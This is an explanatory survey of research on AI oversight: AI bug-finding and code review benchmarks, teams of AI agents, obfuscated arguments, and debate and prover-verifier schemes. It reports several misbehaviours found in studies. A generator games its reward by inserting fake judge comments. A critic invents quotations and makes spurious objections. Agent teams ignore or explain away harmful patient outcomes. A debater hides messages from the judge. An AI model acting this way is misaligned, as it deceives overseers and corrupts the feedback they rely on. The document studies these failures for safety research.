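The code in the CriticGPT experiments was short. The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested AI systems on complete programs, some with millions of lines. The organisers planted vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software, and teams built systems to find and repair them without human help. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025.

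According to *SoK*, a study of the final by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), the organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, modelling them on past vulnerabilities so that an AI system could not simply recall a published flaw. They put 33 flaws in complete programs and 30 in recent changes to a program. To prove that it had found a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or misbehave.

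The AI systems in the AI Cyber Challenge found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11 of them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such vulnerabilities and 12 patches.

The 86% combines the discoveries of all seven systems. It also includes many flaws that can be found without AI, since Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 with ordinary fuzzing. The competing systems found 22 of the remaining 29, probably because AI models could identify what kind of input would reach the flaw. Fifteen of those 22 were in recent changes, so the systems had less code to search.

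Checking the repairs was harder than confirming the flaws. An input that makes a program fail can prove that a bug exists, but the program may still be wrong after it stops failing on that input. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI coding tools the inputs that triggered the planted flaws and asked for patches. Among the patches that passed every automatic check, experts judged 38% of one tool's and 46% of the other's to be wrong. Some of the wrong patches stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of steps without removing its cause. Another prevented a crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of an image.

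### More discoveries than people can check

Results from 2026 come from real software with no planted bugs. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. The Decoder reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, then helped Mozilla find 271 more, some up to 20 years old.

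According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), most AI-written bug reports to open-source projects had been unwanted "slop" a few months earlier. Anyone could quickly produce a plausible false report, but developers needed much longer to show that it was wrong. Mozilla's newer system writes and runs a test to confirm each bug before reporting it, so Mozilla's developers receive evidence they can check.

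Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search 281 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside security firms examined 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. By 22 May 2026, the projects' developers had received 1,596 reports and adopted 97 fixes. Anthropic blames the backlog on a shortage of people to check the findings. Although confirming a reported bug may be much easier than finding it, checking 23,000 of them takes a great deal of work.

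If the firms examined unusually convincing candidates, the false-alarm rate among the other 21,119 could be much higher. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that nobody can tell whether the published successes are representative without knowing how many false alarms the model's unfiltered output contains. It also warns that AI models perform best on software like their training data, such as major browsers, and may do worse on medical devices or industrial equipment. These discoveries show that AI models can find bugs that people missed for years, but not what share of all bugs the models find.

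### AI code review in 2026

Researchers can estimate a detection rate by giving AI reviewers old versions of programs whose bugs people have since found. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each with a known bug. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change joined the shared code, and people found the other half later. The AI reviewers could explore the whole program but had no hint that it contained a bug. The table shows the average of the results for the two halves.

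| Model | Comments per review | Bug found in first comment | Bug found in first five comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3 | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 37% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 39% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.3 | 42% | 72% |

Opus 5 is only about five months newer than Opus 4.6, so the rise from 48% to 72% is very fast. But Opus 5 also wrote nearly three times as many comments, and its lead is much smaller when only the first comment counts. As with CriticGPT, a longer critique is more likely to include the real bug. Yang and colleagues did not measure how many of the other comments were false alarms.

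Together, Opus 5 and the original human reviewers would have caught 82% of the bugs. That figure depends on the researchers' decision to choose bugs so that human reviewers had caught half of them. Opus 5 caught 64% of the rest. The collection also leaves out every bug that nobody has noticed.

The AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs not visible in the changed lines alone. On 800 changes from two large private code collections, where such bugs were more common, their performance fell by up to 25.5%. Some AI reviewers also trusted misleading descriptions and comments, a weakness that entrants in underhanded programming contests exploit in human reviewers.

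*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports lower scores, mainly because the models tested were older. The best model found about a third of 174 bugs that the original reviewers had missed. GPT-5-mini, the only model in both studies, found 34% of these bugs and 33% of the bugs in the larger collection that people had discovered later, so the two tests seem about equally hard. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), AI tools identified about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised.

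Pereira and colleagues rated 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but it found only 8% of the known bugs. A programmer reading its comments would have had little reason to suspect that it missed so many, which is why a team should test a reviewer on known bugs.

Companies may deliberately accept a lower detection rate. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the AI reviewer that checks every code change at OpenAI. They expect engineers to stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so they trained theirs to report fewer doubtful problems. Their rule is that a comment is worth making if

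*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F* > 0,

where *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* is what a correct comment saves, *V* is the cost of checking it and *F* is the additional cost of a false alarm.

For example, suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10 minutes. If a correct comment would save an hour, the reviewer should make it whenever *p* is above 21%. If it would save only 10 minutes, *p* has to be above 75%. These thresholds make sense for accidental bugs. When someone may have planted a bug, missing it could do far more harm, so the reviewer should report weaker suspicions.

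Engineers at OpenAI changed their code after 53% of the AI reviewer's comments on human-written changes and 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by AI. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer could catch many known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, which supports the idea that checking code takes less computation than writing it. However, an earlier AI reviewer had found those bugs, so the test leaves out any that both reviewers would miss. When the reviewer had less computation, its detection rate fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. This matters because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code.

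### Do planted bugs resemble natural ones?

A detection rate for planted bugs may not apply to natural ones. Some programs plant bugs automatically. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes LAVA-M, a collection made by systematically adding memory errors to C programs. *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (2020) describes Evilcoder, a tool that looks for places where harmless code could become vulnerable and alters them.

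Such bugs can look artificial. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) describes a "realism gap", in which the inserted code may have strange variable names or do things that don't fit the rest of the program. A reviewer could then notice the alteration without understanding the bug, as the questioner at Leike's talk feared. Some tools can also plant bugs only in code that a test run has reached, so a collection made with them would leave out the kind of real bug that lies in code no test has reached.

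People can plant more natural-looking bugs, but they may still choose unusual ones. McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs their contractors planted were more serious than ChatGPT's natural ones and harder for people to catch. The comparison exaggerates the difference in difficulty, because a person had already caught each of the natural bugs. Before the researchers added the search for longer critiques, training on planted bugs also taught CriticGPT to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among those bugs.

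The flaws planted in the AI Cyber Challenge were probably more realistic than most, since the organisers based them on past vulnerabilities. But a few were backdoors with an obvious label, and an AI tool could repair these just by deleting them. No system repaired the one backdoor that Zhang and colleagues describe as obfuscated. The changes with planted flaws were also fairly short, between 163 and 1,407 lines, while some changes without planted flaws had more than a million. Since AI reviewers find fewer bugs in larger changes, the 86% may be higher than the same systems would achieve on natural flaws.

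The unplanned vulnerabilities show that the systems can find at least some natural flaws, but they don't provide a detection rate for such flaws to compare with the 86%.

### Teams of AI agents

In most of these tests, the AI system only had to look for errors. Companies increasingly divide larger projects among several AI agents, and one might expect the agents to catch each other's mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same Claude model.

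In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. The researchers, who had not planted a bug, wanted to know whether the agents would notice that their program was missing sick patients and do anything about it.

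The teams' programs usually missed more sepsis patients than the single agents' programs did. With Claude Mythos Preview, teams caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less with two less capable models. But on a second task, in which the agents built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. So a small gap on one task doesn't show that a team will be safe on another.

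Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a separate reviewer, having the programmers review each other, and requiring the manager to approve every part. In some versions, they told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, and neither did a group chat. Braz and colleagues had greatly improved human code review with one instruction about security, but similar instructions were not enough here.

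Agents in teams tended to keep to their own part of the program. They ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, so they found fewer of the harmful results. When they found one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. In the sepsis task, differences in testing, finding and trying to fix problems statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The connection was weaker for the news recommender. An AI model identified these behaviours from the agents' records, and the analysis can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

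The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. Most teams then did about as well as the single agents or better, although teams running on Opus 4.6 still did worse on the news recommender. The researchers tested only Claude models, so teams built from other models may behave differently.

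## Can a false argument be built so that nobody can point to its flaw?

Reviewers missed many of the errors described so far, but someone could eventually point to them. With an obfuscated argument, both sides may know that the conclusion is false, yet neither side, including the one that made the argument, can say which step is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), described this problem after testing the 2018 debate proposal with people as debaters and judges.

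### The debates of 2020

Researchers and paid contractors argued for right and wrong answers to physics questions, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. Barnes and Christiano chose the judges from people recruited online, accepting only those who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The judges could therefore follow an argument but were unlikely to solve the problem themselves.

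At first the dishonest side had many ways to confuse a judge, and the researchers changed the rules to block them. Some debaters dodged questions, so the new rules made each side state explicit claims. The opponent could object to these, and the next round focused on one disputed claim. Debaters could also make true statements that were misleading together, so the rules let an opponent dispute whether they supported the answer.

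Debaters could also exploit ambiguity by using a vague phrase early on and later choosing whichever meaning was convenient. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had earlier described a remedy, cross-examination, in *Writeup*. Researchers can save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, and its opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of how the debate continued, so it can't adapt its answer. People can't be copied, so in one version of the rules a teammate answered instead, after reading only the debate up to that statement.

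Cross-examination forces a debater to commit to one meaning. But someone making an obfuscated argument can commit to every step and answer every question consistently, because they don't know which step is false either.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so it has smaller prime factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has none below a certain size and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which unless they can factor the number. Bob avoided this problem in the prime-counting debate only because he had unlimited computing power.

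This trick probably wouldn't fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard and that failing to name a factor therefore proves little. The physics arguments were harder to discredit. The dishonest side relied on many plausible claims without knowing which were true. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such an argument could be built for every physics question they studied.

### One false step in 100

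Suppose an argument depends on all 100 of its steps, one step is false, and nobody can tell which. A judge who can check only one step will expose the flaw about 1 time in 100. The table shows how the odds change if the judge checks more steps at random or the argument has more flaws.

| Steps checked | Chance of finding a flaw if 1 step in 100 is false | Chance if 10 steps in 100 are false |
|---|---|---|
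| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 67% |
| 30 | 30% | 98% |

Repeating the debate improves the chance of finding a flaw, but slowly. If one step in a 100-step argument is flawed and each debate ends with a check of one random step, there is still a 37% chance that the flaw goes unfound after 100 debates. It takes about 300 debates to have a 95% chance of finding it.

An honest argument of the same length looks almost identical to a dishonest one. A judge who checks one step will find it correct every time if the argument is honest, and 99 times out of 100 if it isn't. If the judge initially considers both equally likely, finding one correct step should raise the probability that the argument is honest from 50% to only 50.3%.

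The debaters' statements don't help much in telling a false argument from a true one, either. In both cases, one debater says the argument is sound and the other says it contains an error they can't find, so an honest critic of a false argument says the same thing as a dishonest critic of a true one.

An honest debater can't always avoid this by giving a shorter argument. Experts often rely on concepts and intuitions that a judge lacks, so they have to spell out much more than they needed to reach the answer themselves. Barnes and Christiano published some honest arguments that were less than half filled in and already had around 30 claims. The largest disagreement over any final claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

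A judge could reject every long argument that depends on all its steps, but would then reject honest ones too. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a debate only if the argument is short enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

### Writing out the whole argument

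A reader of the 2020 report suggested making both debaters write out their full arguments in language the judge understands, so that each could quote the other's unsupported passages. One of the researchers replied that this works only when the arguments are short enough to write down.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves theorems about a similar scheme. One debater writes out every step, the other may object to one of them, and people judge only that step. The scheme is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs little more computation than the reasoning itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

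Obfuscation fails here because the honest debater can go through all 100 steps and recognise the false one. This works only if a person with enough time could have checked the whole argument, and if the debater can accurately predict what people would say about each step.

People don't always agree, so the debaters can also state probabilities. In one example, an AI debater reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and gives a 75% probability that a person would see a clear flaw in that study. If its opponent objects, human raters examine the study, and the first debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

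With such probabilities, the guarantee also depends on how stable the argument is. Small changes in human judgements can change the probability of the final answer by up to *K* times as much. The number of judgements needed grows with *K*², and *K* can be as large as the number of steps if small changes at every step add up. Even when *K* = 1, the constant in the theorem is so large that the published procedure takes 192 × 150² × ln 100 samples, or about 20 million human judgements of one disputed step. A tighter analysis might reduce this number, but the theorem doesn't show that the scheme is practical.

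If these conditions hold, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable. When human judgements are always the same, the honest side always wins.

Long arguments are still a problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach an answer by a short computation, while a version that people could judge would be far too long to write out. The debaters could then explore only part of the argument, so obfuscation would again be possible.

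In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how little of a debate the judge needs to read. In their scheme, Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob gives the location of an error. For a computation with a million steps, the judge reads about 20 bits (zeros or ones) to learn the location and three more to check that step. One wrong step is enough for Bob to win, so the argument doesn't have to be stable.

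But like the 2018 theorem, this result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. It shows that the judge needs to read very little, but it doesn't help a debater who can't find the flaw. It remains an open question whether so little reading would be enough with less powerful debaters.

### Making the author find the critic's mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which the critic no longer has to locate the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into parts. Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and they repeat this on that part. Human judgement decides the last round. Alice gains more when Bob's error is larger, but only if she correctly says which way he is wrong.

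Suppose Alice divides a false argument into four parts, and neither she nor Bob can tell which part is false. Bob gives each part a 25% chance of being false. Alice will probably choose a true part, for which Bob's estimate is off by 25 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, his error is at most about 6 points (1/16). She gains very little by hiding the flaw, because she can't find it herself.

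According to the main theorem, for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can keep her from gaining, on average, from false answers, without using vastly more computation than she does. This holds even if her argument is unstable. But an honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she knows the truth about every part and her argument is stable.

An argument is stable if small errors in its parts can't add up to a large error in its conclusion. If the chance of error in each part is at most *ε*, the chance that the conclusion is wrong is at most *ρε*, where *ρ* is a small number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so *ρ* is 4, and a 1% chance of error in each study gives at most a 4% chance that the majority is wrong. In an argument that needs all of its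 100 steps, *ρ* is 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

The scheme still can't tell obfuscated arguments from true but fragile ones, so it protects the judge by rejecting both. This caution makes sense when accepting a false answer would be much worse than rejecting a true one. Mathematical proofs are typically fragile, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give mathematical claims to a proof checker such as Lean instead.

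The guarantee also covers only average results over many questions, so Alice may still win some debates with a false answer. The limit on Bob's computation grows roughly eightfold with each extra part Alice may use in a round. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists by constructing him with a procedure that needs the correct answers, so developers would have to find him some other way. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the mistake.

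A similar condition applies without a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a judge can verify one AI system's work with spot checks if its answer would stay the same when a small share of the human judgements were wrong. The paper cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for every computation. If the answer depends on every judgement being right, the judge has to check them all.

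### A correct verdict can still carry a hidden message

These theorems are about whether the judge reaches the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies what else a debater can communicate while winning honestly or nearly so. For example, a debater arguing that a bridge is unsafe might choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, which the judge had not asked about.

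The mathematical model by Holland and colleagues uses the doubly-efficient scheme with probabilities. The debater estimates each probability accurately, then shifts it slightly up or down depending on the answer to a hidden yes-or-no question. The researchers prove that small enough shifts hardly affect the debater's chance of winning. The information the debate reveals about the answer grows at least in proportion to both the number of steps and the square of the shift, until the answer is fully revealed.

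The shifts proven safe for the debater are tiny (smaller than 1/2,400 for *K* = 1), so judging by the formula, the debate would need millions of steps to reveal much. A debater who can also choose words and examples may have easier ways to send a message, but the model doesn't cover these.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent object to a persistent shift in one direction. Averaging over 100 steps can reveal shifts a tenth as large as checking a single step can. This gives the judge more work and doesn't stop every kind of hidden message.

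The result is consistent with the earlier guarantees, because the verdict is still right and the debater has no false step to hide. But a company that uses debate to check a safety report would also need to consider whether the debaters were influencing its staff on other matters. The model measures only how much information the debate contains, and Holland and colleagues did not test whether people would notice that information or change their minds.

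### How often do such arguments arise?

Nobody has measured how often obfuscated arguments come up or how often they fool a judge. Barnes and Christiano published examples but no counts. The problem was clearest under the structured rules. In free-form debates, it was less clear how much these arguments helped the dishonest side, because it already had many other ways to cause confusion.

A commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the published physics arguments. The reply was that nobody had tested this systematically, and that AI models might be better than people at making such arguments. Some of the arguments may therefore have had flaws that a better physicist could have found.

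Something similar can happen by accident. Simpson disputed Voevodsky and Kapranov's theorem but could not find the flaw in their proof. We can't infer much from one example about how common such cases are.

There is no good evidence from AI systems yet either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to play the prover and estimator in debates about long reading passages. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the provers' rewards stayed near or below zero. In a published sample, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

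Guan and Hou blame the models' failure to learn on a mismatch between the rewards in the theory and what the models learn in training. Their experiment can't show whether larger models would have the same trouble. They also didn't plant hidden flaws or measure obfuscation, so that failure doesn't show that obfuscated arguments are common or that the scheme fails to stop them.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate needs in order to work. Researchers could learn how urgent a solution is by giving false arguments from debates to several independent experts, telling them the conclusion is wrong, and counting how many can find the false step.

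## Does arguing both sides help a weaker judge reach the truth?

The theorems about debate assume a judge who usually settles small questions correctly, but real judges misread arguments and trust a confident tone. When a judge approves a false answer after a debate, the critic may have missed the flaw, or found it and failed to convince the judge. Most experiments record only the verdict, so readers can't tell which failure occurred, but a few have measured the two separately.

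Researchers put the judge at a disadvantage to imitate people overseeing an AI system that knows more than they do. They hide information from the judge or choose a judge less capable than the debaters.

### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

Most of the earlier experiments hid information from the judge. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a typical design. Two debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and defend different answers to a question about it. The judge can't read the story, but the debaters can show certified quotations from it. For comparison, other judges hear only from a consultant, a single adviser who has to defend the wrong answer half the time. In both cases, a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time.

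The first attempts, by Parrish and colleagues (2022), were debates of one and two rounds between people. They did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* removed the limit on length and let judges ask questions. Debate then helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did.

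Khan and colleagues (2024) found that both human and AI judges became more accurate as AI debaters got stronger, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). That paper extends the work by training the debaters.

However, hiding the story from the judge makes the honest debater's job unusually easy. To expose a false answer, the debater may only need to find the right quotation, and a genuine quotation is strong evidence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage themselves. This suggests that some of the gain came from retrieving evidence rather than checking an argument.

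An overseer may have all the same information as the AI system and still be unable to tell whether its answer is right. An earlier study by Kenton and others, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), tested this case by having weaker AI models judge stronger ones on tasks such as maths and coding, with mixed results. In one encouraging result, the judge accepted wrong answers less often when a debater chose which answer to defend against an opponent than when a consultant chose an answer and argued for it unopposed. Training a debater on the judge's verdicts should therefore reinforce fewer mistakes than training a consultant on them.

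### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Training in a prover-verifier game is meant to make good solutions easier to check, without anyone pointing out flaws to the judge. A helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that convince a weaker model, the verifier, while a deceptive prover is rewarded for wrong solutions that convince it. The verifier learns to tell the two kinds of solution apart. If this works, the helpful prover learns to write in a way that a false solution can't easily imitate.

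Kirchner and colleagues (2024) tried this on school maths problems. The resulting model answered 60% correctly, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They called this loss of accuracy the "legibility tax", according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026).

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from training a model to write checkable solutions. They trained one model to solve the problems and a second to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers. The first model scored 57.0% and the rewritten solutions scored 56.9%, while a single model trained much as in the 2024 study scored only 22.3%. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the single model couldn't reason privately before writing its solution. Kim and Lee also didn't test whether people found the rewritten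 solutions easier to check.

### Training a model against a critic

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most thorough test so far of debate as a training method. They studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge scores a model's attempts at many tasks. The model learns to do whatever earns high scores, which can include reward hacking, or exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of solving the task.

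In the experiment, a generator called Alice writes a solution to a competition maths problem. A critic called Bob reads it and writes a short critique. Both can reason privately before writing. The judge reads the solution and the critique, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. One model plays both Alice and Bob and learns from both sets of rewards.

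The judge was a smaller model that stayed fixed during training. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. Alice started slightly below that level but soon overtook it. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure how training was going.

They compared debate with two alternatives. In one, the judge read Alice's solution without a critique. In the other, a program rewarded Alice for matching the correct answer, which shows roughly how well she could do with perfect feedback. The table shows her highest accuracy on problems not used in training.

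| How Alice earned rewards | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding a critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and perfect feedback, a gain of only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is truly higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

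The more important difference appeared after the peak. Without a critic, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. She began inserting fake comments attributed to the judge or to Bob, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, Alice didn't develop these habits, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

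This stability is valuable because a company training a model on tasks without known answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so it wouldn't know when to stop. But some of the stability may be due to slower learning. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train Alice to write solutions. Alice therefore had less opportunity to discover the judge's weaknesses in the same number of steps.

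The researchers also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Alice did so at first but soon learned during training to ignore the instruction, apparently because it was easier to win with correct solutions. This is a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might not change so readily.

### Critics who win without finding a flaw

In early trials without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and he soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. Alice's accuracy collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which shares its title with the paper. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words prevented this. The main results therefore depend on a restriction that the researchers added after seeing the critic exploit the judge. The researchers expect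 the same problem by default with current models.

A subtle error in a long solution may take more than the allowed 150 words to explain, so a critic who has found it may be unable to convince the judge.

Even with the limit, Bob didn't become an honest reviewer. In some critiques he identified steps that Alice had skipped. In others he complained about supposed ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real, though these complaints rarely won him a majority of the votes. One version of his instructions included confirming correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, because he earned more by objecting.

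Bob behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. He routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. When the researchers let Alice reply, her accuracy improved to nearly what it had been with the stronger judge, though she too resorted to capital letters and accusations. A program could catch the invented quotations by comparing them with Alice's text, which would leave the judge with fewer claims to assess.

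Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie. Once training is over, they keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob matters only for his effect on her. They compare him to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts. This reasoning applies to training, but a company that wants a critic to tell its engineers whether a particular program is safe needs the critic's objections to be true.

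Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes closest to measuring separately how well a model finds errors and how well it convinces a judge of them. They kept Alice unchanged and used the correct answers to train Bob in two ways. In one version, he was rewarded for correctly classifying her solutions as right or wrong, and he learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, he was rewarded when the judge reached the right verdict, and he improved only slowly. The two sets of rewards aren't directly comparable, but the model evidently could recognise many wrong solutions before it could persuade the judge that they were wrong. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too inconsistent to learn from, or that the judge tended not to change its verdict.

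The judge's task may also have made persuasion harder. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, and a flawed argument can still end in a correct answer, as Kempe's did for the four-colour theorem. Pointing to a bad step was therefore not enough to show that the answer was wrong, and the judge might have had to solve the problem itself.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with less capable models and easier problems. According to Kenton and colleagues, the generator became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Both can happen because training of this kind typically reinforces the attempts that score better than others. The generator can therefore improve even if the judge wrongly rejects many good solutions, as long as it rejects bad ones even more often. So a rise in the generator's accuracy doesn't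 show that the critic is honest or that the judge's individual verdicts are reliable.

### When a critic is worth listening to

The experiments by Elasky and colleagues involved no training. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a copy of that model acted as critic. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The critic could agree with the proposer. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended the answer without a critic.

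The table reports the judges' macro-F1 scores, which give equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers. A judge that approved every answer from Claude Opus 4.6 would be right about 61% of the time but score only 0.38. The table also shows how often the judges did some checking of their own when they reached the right verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Score without critic | Score with critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
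|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.77 | 0.91 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.69 | 0.83 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.78 | 0.79 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.74 | 0.74 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. Where it helped, the share of wrong answers the judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many right answers as before. With different instructions to the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was about half as large but still significant.

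Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the last two pairs, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. Even a judge that checked every claim might have gained little, because the critic in those pairs was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. The researchers treat the rule as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs.

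It is still useful, because a developer can test both conditions before relying on a critic. A more obvious test is whether the critic is better at judging answers than at producing them, but a critic can pass that test without giving the judge anything it didn't already have. The stronger model passed in all five pairs, yet in two of them its criticism didn't help the judge.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later post by the same researchers, casts some doubt on how carefully the successful judges were checking. The judge in the larger Qwen pair was right about 88% of the time when the critic was right, but only about 47% of the time when the critic was wrong. The problems the critic got wrong were probably harder, which explains some of the drop. But the researchers suspect that the judges were mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. The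 high rates of checking in the table don't rule this out, since they cover only correct verdicts.

If the judges were just deferring to the critic, the experiments measured the critic's ability to find errors more than the judge's ability to weigh arguments. Deference would be acceptable with an honest critic, but a critic with a reason to mislead could exploit it, as Bob did with the weakened judge. One commenter made the related objection that a critic who is free to agree with the proposer isn't an adversary, and that the method is just a more elaborate grader.

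The post also covers maths problems, where the apparent benefit of debate depends heavily on the comparison. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.75 after a debate, 0.68 after hearing only the proposer defend the answer, and 0.75 when it saw the proposed solution with no defence and no critic. The critic had only undone the harm caused by one-sided persuasion. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge scored 0.66 with the solution alone and 0.83 with a debate, so the critic did more than offset the proposer's persuasion.

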